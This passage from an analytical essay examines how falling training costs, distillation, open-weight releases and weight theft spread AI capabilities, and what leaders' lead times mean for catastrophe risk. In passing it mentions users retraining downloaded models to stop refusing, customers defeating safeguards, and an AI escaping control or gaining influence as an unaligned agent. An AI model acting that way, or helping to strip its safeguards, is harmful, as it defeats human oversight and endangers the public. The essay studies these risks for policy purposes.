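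The results depend on the size of the model being trained. The table shows scores for R1 and for four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 after distillation from R1. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
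| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on the MATH problems, but its science score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Distillation cut the training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by a factor of a few on the science questions.

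Epoch AI lists further limits on distillation. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts. A leader can keep its best models to itself or sell them only to selected customers. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by several times without removing it, and that it saves much more for someone who wants only a narrow set of skills.

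A group that wants one dangerous skill may be in that position, since it doesn't need the breadth that a commercial rival needs. But it can only learn from the answers it gets. If the stronger model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, the follower's training data won't include those answers, although the follower can still learn general skills in biology or programming from the stronger model.

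The essay concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. This is less reassuring for premise 2 than it sounds, because a laboratory that always stays a year behind the leader still reaches every level the leader reached.

### Downloads and thefts

An actor who downloads an open-weight model needs far less hardware to run it than its developer needed to train it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running one takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The downloaded model keeps all its capabilities but runs without the developer's monitoring, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

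A developer can try to leave dangerous skills out of a model before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes techniques for removing harmful material from the training data. These seem to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers can't be sure of finding all the harmful material in such large datasets. Filtering is also unattractive when customers want the dangerous skill. Programming is the main example, since a model that writes good software can also help people break into software.

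Models that people can run on their own machines have improved quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected the scores of over 5,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks. The size needed for an average score of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri used the 25th percentile of size among models that reached that score, so that outliers would not set the trend. This is evidence about modest capability levels, because the best average score in the data was 52 per cent. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

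Theft gives the same file to a single actor and can happen at any time after training, even if the developer never releases the model. The thief is then in the designer's position, as *Misalignment or misuse?* puts it, and can train the model to serve its own ends. Ordinary training makes the file harder to protect because it spreads many copies across different chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop a stolen copy from spreading if only a few people hold it, though they would struggle to verify that no one had copied it again. They could do very little once it had been posted publicly and downloaded thousands of times.

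### From a number of actors to a probability

Take again the invented capability level that costs $1 billion at first. Suppose that five actors can spend that much and that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies their number by ten. Suppose also that every actor with the capability has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing some catastrophe, independently of the others. If *p* is this chance, one actor gets through the year without causing the catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* actors do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them causes it is therefore

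1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Cost of the level | Actors who can afford it | Yearly chance that at least one causes the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 50 | 5% |
| $10 million | 500 | 39% |
| $1 million | 5,000 | 99% |

When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − exp(−*pN*), so the result depends almost entirely on *pN*. A measure that makes every actor ten times less likely to cause the catastrophe therefore offsets only one tenfold fall in cost. If costs fall tenfold a year and the number of actors rises only at the start of each year, the chance of a catastrophe within the first three years is about 43 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the third year. By the end of the fourth year, the chance is over 99 per cent.

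The yearly chance depends heavily on how fast the number of actors is assumed to grow. If each tenfold fall in cost only tripled the number of actors, there would be 135 of them at $1 million and the yearly chance would be 13 per cent. Organisations that can afford a capability also may not have it, since most that could spend $1 million on training an AI model spend it on something else.

The formula counts a year with one catastrophe the same as a year with a hundred. That suits harms where one success is enough to cause disaster, such as a pandemic or an AI system that permanently escapes control. Premise 3 is also most plausible for these harms. Fraud is different because each case adds to the total, and society can absorb a good deal of it. Puri notes that the severity of mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones also depends on scale, so an actor with the same capability level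 but little compute can do much less harm.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

An actor with good intentions can still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member wants only the common good and can take a certain step alone that affects everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value, *V*\*. Each member's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and a member acts if the estimate is positive.

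If the step is harmful (*V*\* is negative), a member wrongly takes it when their error is larger than −*V*\*. The probability of this is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. If the errors are independent, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more that member's estimate is likely to exceed the true value.

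If members' errors in estimating a step's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each member has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging a step with a true value of −1 to be beneficial. The chance that someone acts reaches 50 per cent with only four members. Small groups are much less likely to take a far worse step. With a true value of −3, each member's chance of error is about 0.13 per cent, so the chance that someone acts is under 1 per cent in a group of five, but it is 49 per cent in a group of 500 and over 99 per cent in a group of 5,000.

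One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. AI developers face similar decisions when they consider publishing a model's parameters or running a system that may be unsafe. Even if most declined, the outcome would still depend on the one that judged the risk acceptable.

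People who know about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if two members face such a choice, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and that with four members the threshold rises to 1. Both figures assume that true values are themselves normally distributed around zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not inherent in collective action, because rational agents who know they are fallible act more cautiously. To make this correction, each member needs some idea of how many others could act. Five leading developers know of one another, but a company that has only just become able to afford a capability may have no idea how many others can.

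Members can also discuss the decision, hold a vote or defer to an institution. These remedies get harder to use as the group grows, and a single member can undo a vote by ignoring it. Similarly, Pilz and colleagues expect that an agreement among developers to pause work on dangerous models would be effective only while few actors have the capability.

History offers a reason to doubt that the curse does much harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed a rule of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had too little independent action for other reasons. The objection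 is stronger for reversible harms than for the ones at issue here, because a long record of useful dissent would not make up for one irreversible mistake.

### Who the newcomers are

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the five-thousandth actor has the same 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as each of the first five. The later actors are poorer and may lack the skill, the materials or the desire to cause one.

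In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder towards it. Expertise, money, materials and contacts are rungs, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model may get a well-equipped state programme to the gate but leave a novice far below it. For example, an AI system can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't provide centrifuges or fissile material.

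In biology, much of the work can remain after the AI has done its part. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages of the work. Newer models might do better, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised nearly 300 and got 16 that worked. They were experts with specially trained models and extensive laboratory facilities.

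*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' views on the obstacles to committing crime with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate, a partner who carries out attacks for an established gang, isn't technical. The gang LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code from the internet, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that a gang needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat.

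The same work distinguishes the number of actors from the number of attempts each makes per year. AI could save existing gangs much of the time they spend finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, though they might choose not to attack more often, to avoid attention. Strictly, the exponent in the formula should be the number of attempts, so the danger can rise even without new actors.

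For some harms, almost anyone can now afford the necessary compute. Puri broke past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and fake images into tasks, and estimated the computing power needed to do those tasks with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provide more computing power than his upper estimate for any of the campaigns. He adds that no one has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to carry the campaigns out. If they are, a further fall in the cost of compute will add few attackers, because almost anyone who wants to run such a campaign can already afford the chips.

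Missing inputs can greatly change the earlier result. Suppose that each actor in a new group is a tenth as likely to cause the catastrophe as each actor in the group before it: 0.1 per cent for the first five, 0.01 per cent for the next 45, and so on. The yearly chance with 5,000 actors is then about 1.8 per cent instead of 99. For a biological attack, it may be more useful to count the people who have the laboratory, the skill and the intent, and lack only the AI. There may be few of them, and once they can all afford the capability, further falls in cost add no one else who could carry out an attack.

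A simple count of actors is most informative for accidents with uncontrollable AI systems, because someone who builds such a system needs only the compute to train or run it and a mistaken belief that it is safe, not a pathogen, an accomplice or a wish to do harm. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the leading developers recognise such a model and refuse to deploy it, falling costs will make it more likely that someone eventually builds one.

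### Correlated choices and sudden jumps

The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent. If the main uncertainty is shared, adding actors soon adds little further risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that some physical obstacle makes the catastrophe impossible for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that it is possible and each actor has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing it. The average chance per actor is still 0.1 per cent, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe is now about 4 per cent with 50 actors and about 10 per cent with either 500 or 5,000.

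Actors who use the same model share this kind of uncertainty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that systems that share models, data or infrastructure may also share vulnerabilities. Their failures are therefore not independent. If a widely used model has no dangerous flaw, its thousandth user adds little to the risk of an accident. If it has such a flaw, the first few users may be enough to cause an accident, and the rest may have similar accidents at about the same time. Developers who rely on the same safety tests can also make the same mistake, and keeping their number small then gives much less protection than the unilateralist's curse implies.

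The number of actors may also rise suddenly. If the five actors who can spend $1 billion each have a 20 per cent chance per year of publishing the parameters of a model at the dangerous level, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 67 per cent. If 5,000 actors can run the published model, its publication raises the yearly chance of catastrophe in the original example from 0.5 to 99 per cent, even if the cost of training does not fall. The release of Kimi K3 was an event of this kind, though the model was not necessarily capable enough to make a catastrophe possible.

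Decisions about whether to release model weights are hard to predict. Epoch AI attributes them to government strategy, business incentives and the convictions of chief executives. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024, and the company later seemed to back away from them. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. One release can also make others more likely. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, several other Chinese developers followed, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

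The number of actors with a capability closely follows the gradual fall in training costs only if every developer that reaches it keeps its model's parameters private and secure. Otherwise, the number depends mainly on when a developer first publishes the parameters of a model with that capability, or when someone steals them. Falling costs still matter because they let more developers reach the capability, which makes it more likely that one of them will publish.

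## Which margin matters: the runner-up or everyone else

Once a leader has reached a dangerous capability level, the next actor to get it may be a rival company, a thief or anyone who can download a published model. To compare these, take one fixed level and four dates. The leader reaches the level at date *a* and the runner-up at date *b*. The first unbound actor gets it at date *c*, and a wide set of actors can get it from date *d*. Then

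runner-up margin *R* = *b* − *a*

usable time *U* = *c* − *a*

diffusion margin *D* = *d* − *a*

All four dates must refer to the same level. Comparing the newest models of two companies does not give a margin, because those models are usually at different levels.

By definition, *R* can never be longer than *D*, because a wide set of actors includes several developers, so a second developer must have the level by date *d* at the latest. A wide set will almost certainly include an unbound actor too, in which case *U* is also no longer than *D*. But *U* can be longer or shorter than *R*, depending on whether the runner-up is trustworthy and whether a thief obtains the level before the runner-up does.

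The runner-up always reaches a capability before it spreads to everyone, but statements of the diffusion argument tend to treat the spread as if it came sooner. If the runner-up is three months behind (*R*) and general diffusion takes eighteen (*D*), a leader that only has to worry about general diffusion has six times as long as one with a reckless rival. The diffusion argument is about how much time remains after the leader has dealt with the runner-up. An agreement with the runner-up extends the leader's time beyond the point when the runner-up catches up, but only until the next actor not bound by the agreement catches up too.

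### When wide diffusion sets the limit

If the runner-up is careful, or keeps to an agreement, the leader has until some less careful actor gets the capability, which was Yudkowsky's worry. The agreement has to cover whether the runner-up publishes its model's parameters as well as how it uses the model. If it publishes them, a wide set of actors gets the capability level on date *b*, and the diffusion margin shrinks to the runner-up margin.

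The capability can also leak from the leader. A thief who keeps the stolen parameters private ends the usable time but leaves the diffusion margin unchanged, while one who posts them online ends both. A customer who gets past a model's safeguards also has the capability, at least until the account is closed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, says that every system tested had weaknesses in its safeguards. For some kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to defeat the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A leader that sells access on the day it reaches a dangerous level may therefore have no usable time, however far behind the runner-up is.

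Diffusion also matters more when the leader stops advancing. While it keeps advancing, it can stay about the same number of months ahead of the diffusion frontier, even though each level it passes later becomes widely available. If it stops at a level with a diffusion margin of *D* months, then after *m* months it has only *D* − *m* months before everyone else reaches that level. Stopping does little to slow the followers, because they can still copy what the leader has already done. If the runner-up agrees to stop as well, the actors behind both of them determine how long the pause can last.

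The dangerous level may also lie well below the leader's current one. Suppose the leader passed it ten months ago and its diffusion margin is twelve months. The leader then has two months left, even if it is a year ahead of everyone at the top. This can happen when nobody recognises a danger at first, or when a later discovery makes an older model more dangerous. Toner raises the possibility that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. Similar gains have occurred in ordinary programming. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffold (software that directs a model through a task) raised the average success rate on a test of software repairs by almost 40 per cent over the best models with only basic scaffolding. If a new scaffold lifts a published model over a dangerous threshold, the diffusion margin for that threshold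 is close to zero, because the model's users can install the scaffold.

But preparation can start before date *a*. Toner's adaptation buffer begins when researchers can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before the leader has it. If they forecast it *f* months ahead, society has *D* + *f* months to prepare. In 2025, she judged that researchers could already clearly forecast models that help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. Society can use the extra months to stockpile protective equipment or repair software, but not for work that requires the dangerous model itself.

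### When the runner-up decides

If the runner-up is reckless, *U* equals *R*, unless a thief or a customer gets the capability first. Whether hundreds of other actors get it a year later is then irrelevant to the leader's plan, and agreements with the rest of the field do not help.

The margin over the runner-up also matters most in a winner-take-all contest. Suppose the first developer to reach some level can use its AI systems to speed up its own research so much that its rivals fall further behind every month, or the first country to reach it gains a permanent military advantage. The harm to the others then comes from finishing second, which contradicts premise 3. The leader can spend at most *R* months on anything other than getting ahead. Even if the runner-up is careful, the leader is still under pressure because it may fear losing.

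A policy may lengthen one margin without affecting the other. Toner argues that export controls on chips cannot stop anyone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but could reduce the number of actors able to build the largest computing clusters. Such controls might help a leader in a contest between great powers, where only a few rivals matter, but do nothing against a terrorist group with a downloaded model.

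Anyone who expects a decisive contest still has to explain what the winner does about everyone else. If the winner uses its advantage to stop all later actors from reaching the dangerous level, diffusion is no longer a problem, and premise 4 is false for that winner. If it can't or won't, the capability keeps spreading, and the winner faces the same diffusion margin as any other leader.

### An invented case

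Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous level in month 0 and the runner-up reaches it in month 2. In month 6 another developer publishes an open-weight model at that level, which needs a server with several data-centre chips. By month 18 a smaller open-weight model at the same level runs on a single gaming card. At least one actor not bound by any agreement can afford the server. Usable time then depends on who gets the capability and who keeps to an agreement.

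| Situation | First unbound actor | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up is reckless | The runner-up | 2 months |
| An agreement binds the runner-up | A user of the large open-weight model | 6 months |
| The agreement also stops the large open-weight release | A user of the small open-weight model | 18 months |
| An unbound actor steals the leader's parameters in month 1 | The thief | 1 month |

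The 18-month figure assumes that the ban on open-weight releases is incomplete and somebody still publishes the small model. If nobody publishes a model at this level, a gaming card doesn't help, because it can run such a model but not train one. The timing then depends on the cost of training. If training a model at this level cost $1 billion at first and the cost falls tenfold a year, an unbound group with $10 million can train its own in month 24. A group with $100 million can do so in month 12, which is earlier than the small model and would cut the third row of the table to 12 months as well.

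A leader can lengthen its lead over the runner-up by reaching the level sooner or by holding the runner-up back. Reaching the level two months sooner adds two months to its lead over every actor that arrives independently, though it delays none of them and may speed up followers who copy its methods. Holding the runner-up back by two months adds usable time only in the first row, where the runner-up is the danger.

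The leader will seldom know which row applies. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the runner-up is reckless and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that an unbound actor steals the parameters in month 1. A plan that takes five months then has a 60 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.8) of finishing in time. A plan that takes eight months has no chance unless someone also prevents the open-weight release in month 6.

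### How often the lead changes hands

Many of the available measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 models have held the top score since then, as of June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none stayed there for as long as 100 days.

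The seven-week figure is for individual models, and companies often lead for longer because they overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI held first place for over six months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it. OpenAI led again for seven months, from April to November 2025, with four models in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

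A company can stay in first place for years with a runner-up margin of only a few months at every level, as long as it always releases its next model before anyone matches its last one. OpenAI set a new level with o3 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 matched it less than three months later. OpenAI was still in front because it had released the stronger o3-pro in the meantime.

The table shows the margins at three fixed levels, calculated by subtracting release dates. It uses scores that Epoch AI published, including in its later update on leading models. The runner-up is the first model from a different company to score at least as high.

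| Level | Leader's release | Delay until the runner-up | Delay until an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (score 147) | April 2025 | 2.8 months (Grok 4) | 9.4 months (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5 (150) | August 2025 | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.4 months (Kimi K2.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153) | November 2025 | 0.8 months (GPT-5.2) | Not reached after about 7 months |

GPT-4's 352-day lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was also a runner-up margin, so on this index the margin fell from nearly a year in 2023 to around three months or less in 2025. The individual figures are rough, since Grok 4 and o3 are practically tied and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only about 0.3 points. The open-weight delays are much longer. If the first actor outside an agreement between OpenAI and Google to reach GPT-5's level had been someone who downloaded Kimi K2.6, the agreement would have gained about five months,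 provided it also covered any other developer that reached that level in between.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's own average for how far open-weight models lagged closed ones from January to May 2026 is only four months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it wins in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI requires a strictly higher score, the average rises to six months.

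The remaining difference from the table arises because models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score at least that high. But Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5's score of 150, which was set more than eight months earlier. Nobody knows in advance whether a dangerous level will lie near the top or the bottom of such a jump, so a short average lag could overestimate or underestimate the diffusion margin.

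An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. The UK AI Security Institute used other data for models up to October 2025 and found a lag of four months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and at most eight months on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The institute says that the gap narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, but that its size since then depends on the test.

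Recent results on particular skills are closer to the longer figures. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of roughly seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AI models' scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a seven-month lag there could mean a large difference in what the models can do.

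Some open-weight models come from developers inside an agreement, and some developers outside it do not publish their models. A comparison between countries is useful for agreements that only one government can enforce. Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. If American law bound every American developer and nothing leaked, that lag would be roughly the time until the first developer outside the law's reach caught up. The usable time would last longer if that developer were careful.

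### From the data centre to a gaming card

A large open-weight model usually needs more hardware than an individual owns. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. That lag is much shorter than the "couple of years" that Toner had described as common a few months before.

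The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, which had come out less than eight months earlier. But on GPQA-Diamond, the set of advanced science questions, it scored 71 per cent and o1 scored 75. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the frontier models of 2026 may be harder to match on a single card.

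The date when a capability can run on a gaming card matters less as a deadline than it may seem. An unbound actor that can rent or buy a server gets the capability earlier, when the large open-weight model appears. The later date matters for actors who can't afford a server or don't want to leave records with a rental company. It also matters for policy, because a government can inspect data centres far more easily than gaming computers.

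### Months and capability

A leader's advantage can shrink when measured in months but grow when measured in capability. If the frontier advances by *v* points a year on some index and a follower is *m* months behind, the capability gap is about *v* × *m*/12 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the old rate, a follower nine months behind would be 6 points behind. If it cut its lag by a third, to six months, it would be 7.5 points behind at the new rate, which is a quarter more than before.

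The same formula can be used to check the published lags. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the leaders on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. That is close to the six-month lag under the strict rule and well above the headline figure of four months. The four-month figure is best understood as the shortest lag that is plausible given the uncertainty in the scores.

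The October 2025 analysis put the gap at 7 points, or three months, but the more recent figure of 8 points doesn't show that the gap is growing, because the scale changed between the two. In October 2025, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 scores. The more recent 8 points are similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. To compare gaps over time, all the models must be scored on the same version of the index.

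Which unit to use depends on what the leader wants to do with its lead. Months at a fixed capability level measure usable time, which is how long the leader has before another actor can cause the same harm. A leader whose diffusion margin falls from twelve months to six has half as long to prepare, even if it is further ahead in capability than before. The gap in capability matters if the leader hopes to protect others with its stronger systems after the weaker ones have spread. Index points are only a rough guide to that protection, because a higher score does not mean the stronger model can stop an attack that the weaker one makes possible.

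### What parity on a benchmark can hide

The same model can have very different lags on different indices. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Intelligence Index in June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GLM-5.2 was 3.5 points below GPT-5.4, and a closed model had first reached GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier. The error margins overlap, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a leader relying on the Intelligence Index would think it had about half as much time as one relying on the Epoch index.

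Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Second, leading companies do not always release their best models, and an unreleased model usually has too few public scores for the index. For example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is in the data without a score. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before anyone outside can test it, release dates understate its lead by four months. Followers would reduce this error if they also held models back, but a developer that plans to give its model away has less reason to wait.

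Long tasks are another possible source of hidden gaps. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that open models may struggle more with tasks that take many steps, which would explain why the lag on METR's tests was twice that on the Intelligence Index. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time looks almost equal on single questions to one that does so 97 per cent of the time. Over 50 steps that all have to succeed, the first finishes about 61 per cent of the time and the second about 22 per cent.

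Use by paying customers provides a different kind of evidence. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although its release in January 2025 had seemed to show that open-weight models had caught up. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely too strong for such a widely available model. But if they are broadly right, the practical lag in early 2025 was much longer than the benchmarks implied and has since shortened, even though the slight rise in the average lag from three months to four would suggest that it has lengthened.

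All of these reasons would make the true diffusion margin longer than the measured lag, which favours the leader. For narrow capabilities, the margin can be shorter than the measured lag, because an attacker who needs only one skill can train a published model for it without matching the leader in anything else. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments on persuasion, small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger and more expensive ones, and this training had more effect than increasing model size. For a skill like that, general indices may overstate the time a leader has, because the models attackers need could already be available while the open-weight average is still months behind.

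## Whether a stronger defender can offset many weaker attackers

Premise 3 holds that the harm depends on the level an attacker reaches, whatever its rank, and premise 4 that the leader cannot outmatch everyone who gets there. Both fail wherever a stronger defender can cancel a weaker attacker's efforts. A simple condition shows what is in dispute. Let *a* be the capability of the attacker's AI and *d* that of the AI protecting the target. Let *T* be the lowest level at which the attack is possible, and *g* the largest gap at which the attacker can still get past the defender. The attack succeeds if

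*a* ≥ *T* and *d* − *a* ≤ *g*.

If *g* is unlimited, only the attacker's absolute level matters and premise 3 holds fully. If *g* is small, a defender that stays far enough ahead is safe even after everyone has reached *T*.

A leader that relies on a small *g* cannot easily pause development. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 index points a year, attackers are six months behind, and *g* is 5 points. The gap is 7 points, so the defence holds. If the leader pauses and the attackers continue at the same pace, the gap falls below 5 points in less than two months. Repairs already made would keep working, so real protection would fade more slowly, but the leader still has less time to pause than the six-month lag suggests.

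### The case for the defender

The defender's main advantage comes from the performance effect: efficiency gains that help followers also raise the level of capability a rich developer can reach. Pilz and colleagues argue that large investors could use this lasting advantage to build tools that find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them, or that detect attacks and disinformation automatically. Even where a better model no longer helps, these investors can use their greater inference compute to run more copies of a model or run it faster.

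The number of attackers may matter little if the defender's model finds every flaw that last year's model could find. Once the defender has repaired those flaws, a thousand attackers with last year's model are no more dangerous than one. The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of *N* actors causes a catastrophe overstates the risk here, because each repair stops all of them at once. But if luck plays a part in the search, the stronger model may miss a flaw that a weaker one finds, and each additional attacker makes that more likely.

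Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated a similar idea more generally. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with AI systems they can trust control the rest. Those people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, copy what it does, and expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

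Christiano uses this as a working assumption and lists ways it could fail. If nobody can make capable AI systems trustworthy, people have no equally good strategist on their side. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them without facing the same threat. In the comments on the essay, he adds that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

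Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that an AI which respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that users need only want their AI to gather flexible influence on their behalf, and that a still more capable AI would guide the first AI's judgement of which resources are useful. Dai suspected him of using a narrow notion of users' preferences when arguing that the systems are safe and a broad one when arguing that they can compete, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

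A more basic limit is that the assumption concerns shares of long-run influence, and people could keep 99 per cent of that influence while still suffering an appalling attack along the way. Copying the strategy of an attacker who only wants to destroy is also useless as a defence, since releasing a second pathogen protects nobody from the first. The assumption therefore applies much better to a leader facing rivals who want power than to one facing terrorists.

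### Where extra capability stops helping

A leader can be far ahead in general but have no advantage on the task that matters. Pilz and colleagues use the term "performance ceiling" for the point beyond which more compute adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Some ceilings are technical, because the model already performs as well as its data and design allow. The researchers who proposed this kind of ceiling saw it only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were far from it. Other ceilings are practical. Better recognition of rare words doesn't improve a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise ten commands. Efficiency keeps improving after the leader reaches a ceiling, so followers catch up.

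Attacks can have practical ceilings too. If the leader's model produced a working design for a weapon 99.9 per cent of the time and a follower's model did so 95 per cent of the time, the leader's model would fail one-fiftieth as often. This would make little difference to an attacker using the follower's model, who would nearly always succeed within one or two attempts.

Defence may still have room to improve when attack does not, but an improvement protects only the defenders who adopt it. Suppose 98 per cent of 10,000 organisations install a software patch within a month. A criminal who will rob anyone still has 200 targets, while a spy who wants one particular organisation's files has a 2 per cent chance of finding it unpatched. A more capable model could have written a better patch without changing either number, because the exposed organisations haven't installed it.

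### When both sides invest more

AI may strengthen attackers and defenders at the same time, and the balance between them can shift even if neither improves relative to the other. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks through software vulnerabilities in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In both models, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Pilz and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that the balance varied greatly across military scenarios and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

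A simplified version of the software case shows why. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of the other. The defender repairs what it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

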